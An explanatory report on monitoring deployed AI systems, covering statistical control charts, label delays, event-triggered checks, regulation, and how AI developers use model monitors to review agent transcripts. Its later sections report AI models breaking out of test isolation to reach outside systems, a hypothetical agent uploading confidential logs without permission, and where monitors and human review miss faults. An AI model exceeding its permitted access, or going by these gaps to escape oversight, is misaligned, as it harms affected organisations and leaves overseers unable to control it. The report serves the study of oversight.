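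She might instead divide the 200 answers into 24 hourly samples of about eight, and she would expect an average of 0.4 flawed answers in each. Under the three-sigma rule, she would investigate whenever at least three of the eight had a flaw. Such small counts do not follow a bell curve, so she would get a false alarm about once a week.

### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart is slow to detect a small, lasting change because it tests each result separately. Suppose the average daily count rises from 10 to 13. A count of 20 is still unusual, so weeks may pass before one occurs, even though most days are now slightly worse than normal.

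The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these small excesses together. The reviewer chooses a reference value halfway between the normal average and the level she wants to detect, here 11.5. Each day she adds the new count to a running total and subtracts 11.5. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero so that earlier low counts can't mask a later increase. She raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, commonly about five standard deviations, or 15 in this case.

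| Day | Flawed answers | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | +3.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 13 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 16 | +4.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 15 | +3.5 | 15.5 (alarm) |

None of these counts is close to the Shewhart limit of 20. The chart also suggests when the trouble began, since the total was last zero on day 1. The next table compares the two charts on results that follow a bell curve, with both set to give one false alarm in 370 checks.

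| Lasting shift in the average | Shewhart: checks until alarm | CUSUM: checks until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The Shewhart chart is slightly quicker for large, sudden faults, and many operators would want both. Neither chart works well without an accurate baseline. If the 5% baseline came from a lucky month and the normal rate is 6%, the CUSUM will soon raise an alarm about a system that has not changed.

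### Tests that allow constant looking

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single check. A team that tests each day's sample at the usual 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks. Control charts make false alarms rarer, but they don't limit the overall chance of one. A chart that averages one false alarm per 370 checks has a 63% chance of raising at least one within a year of daily checks.

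Some newer tests, called anytime-valid tests, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks at the results. One kind works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that more than 10% of answers are wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the gambler's money by 2.8, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 10% are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how long the gambler plays. The team can therefore update the total after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life. If 30% of answers are wrong from the start, the alarm comes after about 20 answers.

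In this test, the gambler loses money while the system works well, so a later fault takes longer to detect. After 100 answers at a 10% error rate, less than a hundredth of a cent is typically left. If the rate then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes more than 80 answers instead of 20. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses a version that tops the money up to $1 before each bet, much as a CUSUM resets to zero. The guarantee then covers a fixed stretch of use. The chance of a false alarm within the first *m* answers is at most *m* divided by the alarm threshold, so a 5% limit over 10,000 answers requires a threshold of $200,000. Reaching that threshold at a 30% error rate also takes about 80 answers, but a longer good period before the fault no longer lengthens the wait.

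Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a different anytime-valid test in 2022. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. The 2022 test calculates a lower bound on the system's average error rate since deployment and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the test averages over the whole deployment, a long period of good performance can delay the alarm for a new fault. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, with a tolerance of two percentage points. The average doesn't pass 7% until 25 days after the jump, even if every error is known.

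### When the right answers come late or never

All these methods require knowing which outputs were wrong. The correct answer for an output is called a label, and getting one may take an expert or a long wait. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the examples of a clinician reviewing a patient's chart and a pathologist confirming a diagnosis. If a hospital's model predicts whether patients will return within 30 days, the hospital can't confirm that a patient stayed away until the 30 days have passed. Checking daily doesn't remove that wait from the detection delay.

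Operators therefore often monitor the inputs instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as a hospital admitting older patients. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, as when a new treatment lowers the risk for patients of every age. Monitoring only the inputs can detect data drift but not concept drift.

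In an example from Cao, a model trained to predict incomes in California had a 17.1% error rate there. Inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An operator who saw only the inputs could not have told which of the two places needed attention.

Even with labels, a change in a model's results may not show what caused it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked two models month by month at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicted suicidal behaviour and was measured by how many patients staff had to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021. The hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients,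 and in the original group the figure was still 22. The other model predicted readmissions. In its last year, fewer patients may have returned than it predicted, which could mean either that the model had become less accurate or that care had improved.

Another substitute for a label is the output of other software. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a monitor for software that looks for brain bleeds on scans. Five independent models examine the same scan, and the monitor treats disagreement with the main model as a sign of uncertainty. This works immediately and doesn't require access to the main model's inner workings, but all six models can agree on a wrong answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them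 with the AI's predictions. According to the review, this process can also be wrong, so operators have to check the source of the labels as well as the model.

Zhang and colleagues combine many machine labels with a few reliable ones. Suppose a judge model reads 10,000 of the retailer's answers and marks 4% as wrong. Experts also read a random 200 of them and mark 7% as wrong, while the judge marks 5% of the same 200. The judge underestimates the error rate by two percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 4% + 2% = 6%. The experts' 7% alone would have been too high, because the sample happened to include more faulty answers than usual. The correction works even if the judge is poor, but the judge's labels then add little precision, and the method can give them less weight. In their tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications, the method monitored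 error rates more accurately and raised alarms sooner than existing methods, with or without labels.

### When staff act on the predictions

A useful prediction can appear wrong because people acted on it, an effect researchers call performativity. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital, and 40 of them would return without extra care. Staff arrange follow-up appointments, which prevent half of those returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the share of correct warnings appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

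One remedy is to monitor only the patients who received ordinary care, since the model's warnings did not alter their outcomes. But the model judged most of these patients to be at low risk, so its overall error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on other patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare patients with similar predicted risks. About 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the problem, and a CUSUM chart adds up the departures from that rate. The approach is valid if the treatment decision depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if unrecorded factors bias the comparison by the same amount throughout.

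In the simulations, too much trust in the model could hide a fault. Clinicians with high trust treated nearly everyone above a 50% predicted risk and almost nobody below it. When the fault mainly affected high-risk patients, this trust made detection take much longer, because few of those patients were left in the monitored group. When the fault affected high-risk and low-risk patients equally, trust made little difference to detection time.

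They also tried the method on past patient records from the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019. The chart began to climb in May 2020, but the alarm came roughly half a year later, late that year. Feng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including changes in anti-nausea medication and in who had surgery during the pandemic. They had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made the delay longer.

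A second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compared six ways of monitoring a readmission model with a naive method that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive method's speed varied widely across twelve simulated settings. It was the fastest to detect the fault when all patients were affected, partly because its accuracy figure had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

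The most sensitive of the methods that accounted for treatment looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup of patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret than a fall in average accuracy, and a small flaw present from the start can trigger one. Feng and colleagues also tested randomly assigning patients to follow-up or ordinary care, which removes the bias. Random assignment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* adds that leaving some patients untreated for comparison may be unethical or against the rules.

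### Deciding which outputs to label

If expert labels are expensive, an operator can buy more of them when something looks wrong. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, posted in 2021 and published in 2022) develops this idea. The method continuously monitors the unlabelled inputs and uses them, together with a few expert labels, to estimate the model's current accuracy. It requests another label when the estimate becomes uncertain enough to justify one. In tests on data that drifted in various ways, it outperformed existing monitoring methods.

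Cao's 2026 study measures how much time the same idea saves. Suppose the operator can label only 1% of outputs and labels every hundredth one. If a fault begins just after a label, 99 outputs pass before the next one, and the operator then still needs enough labels to be sure of the fault. Cao proved that, in the worst case, no schedule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of wait, even if it adapts. A monitor that watches the inputs can avoid the wait when the harmful change also alters the inputs. It starts requesting a label for every output as soon as the inputs look different, but raises an alarm only if the labels show too many errors.

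Cao tested the methods on US census data, using one model that predicted income and another that predicted travel time. When a harmful change also shifted the inputs, the best label-only rule took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect it as the input-triggered rule. The gap was widest when the operator could label only 0.2% of outputs. The table gives results for the income model with a 1% label budget, including a hybrid that uses both kinds of trigger. Runs without an alarm count as 200,000 outputs.

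| Method | Average delay when inputs shift | Average delay when inputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input-triggered | 1,063 to 2,030 outputs | 136,060 outputs; no alarm in 153 of 500 runs |
| Label-only | At least 3.4 times as long | 4,906 outputs |
| Hybrid | About the same as input-triggered | 9,614 outputs |

The hybrid protects against both kinds of fault, but because it splits the budget, it takes about twice as long as the label-only rule to detect a fault when the inputs stay the same. The input-triggered method also reacts to harmless shifts. When Cao moved the income model to DC, the method requested more than 99.7% of all labels, even though the model became more accurate there. The 1% budget had applied only to normal conditions, so an operator would need a separate cap on label requests after a shift, or a rule for accepting the new inputs as normal.

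*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests instead labelling the cases on which a group of models is most uncertain. These often come from areas where the deployed model does badly, so the operator may find a fault sooner. But the error rate among these cases will usually be higher than the system's overall rate. To estimate the overall rate, the operator has to give every output some chance of selection and weight each label by the inverse of that chance.

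*MLDemon* and Cao's model both assume that a label arrives as soon as the operator requests it. That is realistic for the retailer, whose supervisor can check an answer against the returns policy in a minute. But a hospital that has to wait 30 days for an outcome can request every label on the first day of a fault and still learn nothing from them until the outcomes arrive.

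## Events and rules that prompt a check

The best check interval depends on how often faults begin and how much harm they do, and a single change can suddenly alter both. Suppose a weekly review on Fridays suits the retailer's assistant while it only answers questions. On Monday, the retailer also lets it issue refunds. A mistake can now cost money immediately, nobody has seen how the assistant handles refunds, and the next review is four days away.

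A new model version or a new group of users can change the risk just as suddenly, as when Vanderbilt's hospital began applying its suicide-risk model to a much broader group of patients.

An incident elsewhere is a reason for the retailer to check its system again, even if the system hasn't changed. If another shop finds that the same language model generates made-up delivery dates, the retailer's assistant may have been doing so for months. NIST left open whether checks should follow a schedule or events, but an operator can use both.

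### A maximum interval plus named events

A combined rule might require a full check at least every *T* days and a check within a set time after any event on a list. The next check is due at whichever deadline comes first. For the retailer, the list could look like this.

| Event | Example | What to check first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or settings | The vendor upgrades the language model | The same 200 questions, put to both versions | Before release |
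| New source material | An employee uploads a returns policy | Questions that the document answers | Two hours |
| New tool or permission | The assistant can issue refunds | Test refunds, then every real one for a week | Before release |
| New group of users | The chat opens to wholesale customers | A random sample of their conversations | One day |
| Removal of a safeguard | An engineer deletes an old filter | The fault that the filter prevented | Before release |
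| Incident elsewhere | Another shop reports invented delivery dates | Past logs, for the same fault | Two days |
| Warning from users | Complaints pass a control limit | The conversations behind the complaints | Same day |

The deadlines are only examples. They should be shortest where a fault could cause irreversible harm, and for those events the check has to come before the change takes effect.

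To see what the list adds, suppose the retailer makes one significant change a month, 70% of its faults begin with such a change, and every check catches the faults it looks for. With weekly checks alone, the average detection delay is 3.5 days. Adding a test two hours after each change, even one that covers only what changed, reduces the average to 0.7 × 2 hours + 0.3 × 3.5 days, or about 1.1 days. One more scheduled check a month would reduce it only to about 2.8 days. But if only a fifth of faults began with a known change, the extra scheduled check would reduce the average about as much as the test after each change.

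A test that covers only the change should not delay the next full check. Otherwise a series of small changes could put it off indefinitely, and faults unrelated to those changes would remain undetected.

Somebody also has to notice each event. A vendor may alter a rented model without announcing it, and customers may start using the assistant in a way that nobody planned. The maximum interval between checks is meant to catch faults that follow from unnoticed changes like these. When the retailer makes a change itself, the simplest rule is that whoever makes it has to request the check. In the example of the two returns policies, only the employee who uploaded the new one knew on Monday morning that anything had changed.

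A run of clean results may not justify dropping an event from the list. If 30 checks after 30 uploads find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as one upload in ten, by the rule of three. That rate might be acceptable for updates to a returns policy, but not for a change that lets the system move money.

### Three bugs that routine evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some answers from Claude, the company's family of AI models, worse than usual in August and early September 2025.

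| Bug | Began | First fix or rollback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude sometimes ignored the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |

The routing bug at first sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. The fix took until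 mid-September to reach every platform.

Throughout this period, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, its engineers made spot checks, and it released changes to small groups of users first. None of this revealed the decline that users began reporting in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation, which uncovered all three bugs. By then, the routing bug had been running for about three weeks.

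Sample size was probably not the main problem. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a random sample of 200 had an 80% chance of containing at least one of them. But a reviewer would also have had to recognise that the answer was worse than it should have been. Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the damage because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find the examples needed to identify and reproduce the bugs.

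Event triggers alone would not have solved this either. Two of the bugs arrived with new deployments, and Anthropic already tested new deployments. The tests happened at the right time but were not sensitive enough, so *p* in the delay formula was low. A low *p* weakens a check prompted by an event as much as a scheduled one.

A more complete list of events might have helped with the traffic change of 29 August. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change, which they considered routine. A dated record of every change, including infrastructure changes, next to a chart of complaints would have made it easier to see that the two coincided.

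The third bug supports another entry on the list. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault. In August they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and exposed a deeper fault that it had been hiding. The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

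Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, which makes each check more likely to find a problem. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, which would shorten the interval between checks, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It still asked users to keep reporting problems.

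### A search that another company's disclosure prompted

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evidence had been in the logs, but nobody had found it before this review. The incidents occurred in tests, mostly of models before release, but evidence in the logs of ordinary customer use can be missed in the same way.

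Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so it went undetected for about three months, although the search took only about a day.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. A check of the network settings might have found the cause without anyone reading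 a transcript, because the test machines had an internet connection they were not supposed to have.

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search and showed it what to look for. A monthly review of the logs would have happened sooner, but it would have found the incidents only if the reviewer had thought to look for internet access. Even an operator that already checks often therefore has good reason to run a check after an incident at another organization.

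To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent in July to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for at least six months. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of this incident to 9 September.

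Anthropic then searched far more widely, across roughly 481 million transcripts. They included many evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, as well as records from model training. The search had two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

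Anthropic reported in September that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. At thirty seconds each, the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have taken a person about 77,000 hours to review, so reviewing them all by hand was not realistic. Finding the four incidents again is only modest evidence that the method works, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Claude also would not have seen the transcript of an incident that left none of the signs the scan looked for.

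The July gap also shows why an operator planning a similar search should first list the records that could contain the fault, then confirm afterwards that the search covered them all. The retailer, for example, would need to know whether its logs include conversations from the mobile app.

### Whether Anthropic would have found the incidents anyway

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic in August about the incidents and found its reply insufficient. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) noted that the April incident had gone undetected for about three months and that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own."

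Anthropic had presented the matter differently in July, stressing that it had found the incidents through a proactive review and that the two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the activity themselves. It also accepted that validating internet access before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner. The dates support Casar on the main point, because the existing reviews missed the April incident for months, though nobody can know whether they would have found it eventually.

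Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said which period and models the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

The letter describes a different kind of failure at OpenAI. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication by the models as early as late May, but that this was not escalated as significant. That was about eight weeks before the public disclosure. Listing an event as a trigger for a check is of little use if the person who sees it doesn't recognise it or has nobody to tell. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. These are sensible questions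 for any operator to answer in advance.

Anthropic has since added checks of both kinds. It now asks outside testers of its pre-release models to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, so each new evaluation triggers a check. During the run, an automated monitor should watch continuously and, if the model goes beyond the permitted scope, alert a person and end the exercise. In its own test environments, Anthropic installed a monitor that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access.

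### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the laws on medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about returns would probably be in neither group, so the retailer would have to set its own rule. For high-risk systems, the Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

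In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, so neither article binds anyone yet in December 2026.

In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that human overseers can understand what it can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The later clauses, which activemind.legal reproduces, add that overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. The article sets no interval between checks. For remote biometric identification,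 such as picking a face out of a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's clause on automation bias. It examines how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, and concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. The retailer's supervisor might know about automation bias and still approve too many items if she had only thirty seconds for each.

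Article 26 covers deployers and comes closer to a trigger rule. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, the deployer has a general duty to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. An interval could therefore come from the instructions, though the article does not supply one. Two events require action:

- If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
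- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Both triggers apply only after the deployer has noticed something, so they do little to speed up detection. Article 26 is also more specific than Article 14 about who the overseers should be. It requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

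Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for a search like Anthropic's. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the evidence of the January incident would have been gone by August. An operator that wants to search its logs after an incident elsewhere should consider keeping them longer.

Article 72 requires providers to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The system must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the product still complies with the Act. This is a general duty, and the article doesn't specify how often providers must check. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, partly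 to let providers adapt the plan to their organisations. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

It is not entirely clear when Article 72 took effect. The article is outside the sections that the omnibus postponed, and *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) that the omnibus did not change that date. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, accordingly lists the monitoring duty as applicable since August for high-risk systems in certain regulated products.

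The article seems to have little practical effect so far, because providers are supposed to monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until 2027 or 2028. Under the amended Article 111, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before those dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A significant redesign after the deadline therefore triggers a check, because it brings the system under all the high-risk rules, including the assessment that the Act requires before sale.

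### Codes and guidance with intervals and triggers

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, resembles the combined rule more closely than the Act does. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Signatories choose when to run lighter evaluations during a model's life, and can base these trigger points on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, or wider access for users. They also update their report on a model's risks when they have reason to believe its conclusions no longer hold. Reasons can include further training, new tools, and serious incidents involving the same or a similar model. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July could qualify.

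With some exceptions, signatories to the code also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and they review their overall safety framework at least once a year. These intervals are for reassessing risk, and six months is far too long to wait between checks of a live system's answers. The code assigns responsibility for risk within the company but, unlike Article 14, doesn't list what an overseer must be able to do.

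The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers US federal agencies' own use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about access to benefits, agencies must monitor the system and carry out periodic human review, but the memorandum does not define "periodic". Its 2024 predecessor, M-24-10, required human review at least once a year and after significant modifications, and M-25-21 dropped both requirements. Agencies must still train the people who operate high-impact systems and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.

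The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concentrates on changes. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI-enabled device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Each update therefore triggers a test that the manufacturer and the regulator agreed on in advance. This approach suits planned changes, but a device can also get worse because its patients change while its software stays the same, and then no update triggers a test. The guidance mainly covers the manufacturer's tests and sets no general standard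 for the clinician who supervises the device.

In 2011, US bank regulators combined scheduled checks with checks prompted by changes. Their guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called for banks to review each model at least once a year, more often if warranted, and to validate material changes. It also called for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. Banks were also expected to monitor models between reviews. With the annual review alone, a fault would go unnoticed for six months on average.

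| Rule | Interval | Trigger | Human overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | None | None | Able to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | None; general duty to monitor | Suspected risk or serious incident | Competent, trained, with authority and support |
| AI Act, Article 72 (formally from August 2026) | None; general duty to monitor | None | Not specified |
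| EU general-purpose AI code (July 2025) | Six months for reports on top models; a year for the framework | Changes to the model or its tools; serious incidents | No standard for reviewers of outputs |
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | "Periodic" | None specified | Trained operators, suitable oversight |
| FDA change control plans (December 2024) | None | Each planned change; changes outside the plan | No general standard |
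| SR 11-7 (2011) | At least once a year | Material changes | Informed, objective and influential reviewers |

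## How automated monitors review AI agents and what reaches a person

No AI developer could have people read everything its agents do, whereas a bank can have people review each of its models once a year. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the monitors that watch them. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI models to review their agents' work, and people see only a small part of it.

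### From transcript to reviewer

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly data job keeps failing. The agent reads some logs and runs a few commands, but meets an error it can't resolve. It uploads one of the logs to a public log-analysis website, finds the cause and reports that the job now works. The log contained confidential data, and the engineer hadn't asked for an upload. OpenAI's monitors have caught real agents attempting to upload files to the public internet.

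The record of the session, called a transcript or trajectory, contains the engineer's request, the files the agent opened, each command with its result, and the final message. It may also contain the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. The reasoning can help distinguish a mistake from something worse. The agent was probably confused if it wrote that the website was an internal company tool, but a reviewer should worry more if it wrote that the engineer would object.

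The monitor in the system that OpenAI described in March 2026 was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It received the full conversation, including the agent's commands and chain of thought. With this material, a monitor can check the upload against the engineer's request and detect that the final message left it out. A filter that received only the upload command could not determine whether anyone had permitted it.

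Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. This is a risk for a developer that monitors its agents with the same model or a closely related one. OpenAI runs several monitors over each transcript, including older models. As with repeated checks, an extra monitor helps only if it catches faults that the others miss.

The monitor also gives each case a severity. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and more serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues a hidden aim. The uploaded log would more likely count as moderate, since the agent was only trying to finish its task. Moderate alerts went to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. The reviewer is therefore a specialist who has to work out from the transcript what the engineer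 wanted.

OpenAI said it sent more severe cases to human review within 30 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues interpret the 30 minutes as the time from the end of a conversation to the monitor's review of it. On that reading, an upload ten minutes into a six-hour session could reach the reviewers' queue more than six hours after it happened. The case would then wait until somebody opened it.

Anthropic uses a blocking monitor and an offline monitor that goes through transcripts afterwards. Software then filters the offline monitor's flags and a model summarises them. People read about 50 transcripts a week, almost always within a week of the session.

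The filter and the summary can each leave out a fault that the monitor caught. If the summary of the engineer's session read "fixed a failing job with the help of an outside tool", a person who read only that would have little reason to open the transcript. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarisation and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

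Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for both the blocking and the offline monitors. The blocking monitors stopped one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in all, while the offline monitor flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a transcript contains many decisions. If the average transcript held 50 decisions and each block fell in a different transcript, the blocking monitors would have stopped a decision about once every 940 transcripts, close to the offline rate.

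### The share that people read

OpenAI's March account covered five months and tens of millions of internal coding transcripts. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them in red-teaming exercises by the company's own staff. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from these figures that 0.001% to 0.01% of transcripts went to people. The estimate is a range because "tens of millions" could mean anything from 10 million transcripts, of which 1,000 is 0.01%, to 100 million, of which it is 0.001%.

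Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues work it out from the flags:

1. The offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. These are one or two in every thousand, so the total must be 50 million to 100 million a week.
3. People read about 50 of them, which is 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total.

That is between one transcript in two million and one in a million. The flag rate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes the oversight of agents as one of three things the public should be able to track. The number of transcripts that people read comes from the August risk report, so the estimate assumes that both publications describe the same monitor and similar weeks.

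| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | The most-used internal platform |
| Transcripts | Tens of millions in five months | 50 to 100 million a week (estimate) |
| Flags | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | About 100,000 a week |
| Sent to or read by people | About 46 a week | About 50 a week |
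| Share of transcripts | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The share of transcripts that reached people is 10 to 200 times higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic, but the weekly number was nearly the same because OpenAI's monitor handled far fewer transcripts. It handled between half a million and five million a week, while Anthropic's handled at least 50 million some months later. The percentages therefore don't show that OpenAI's staff were more thorough.

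Neither company's figures cover everything its agents do. Anthropic's cover only its most-used platform. At OpenAI, the unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups. Out of tens of millions of transcripts, 0.1% is 10,000 to 100,000, or 10 to 100 times the number of moderate alerts. Agents in unusual setups may also have unusual permissions, so their faults could differ from those in the monitored traffic.

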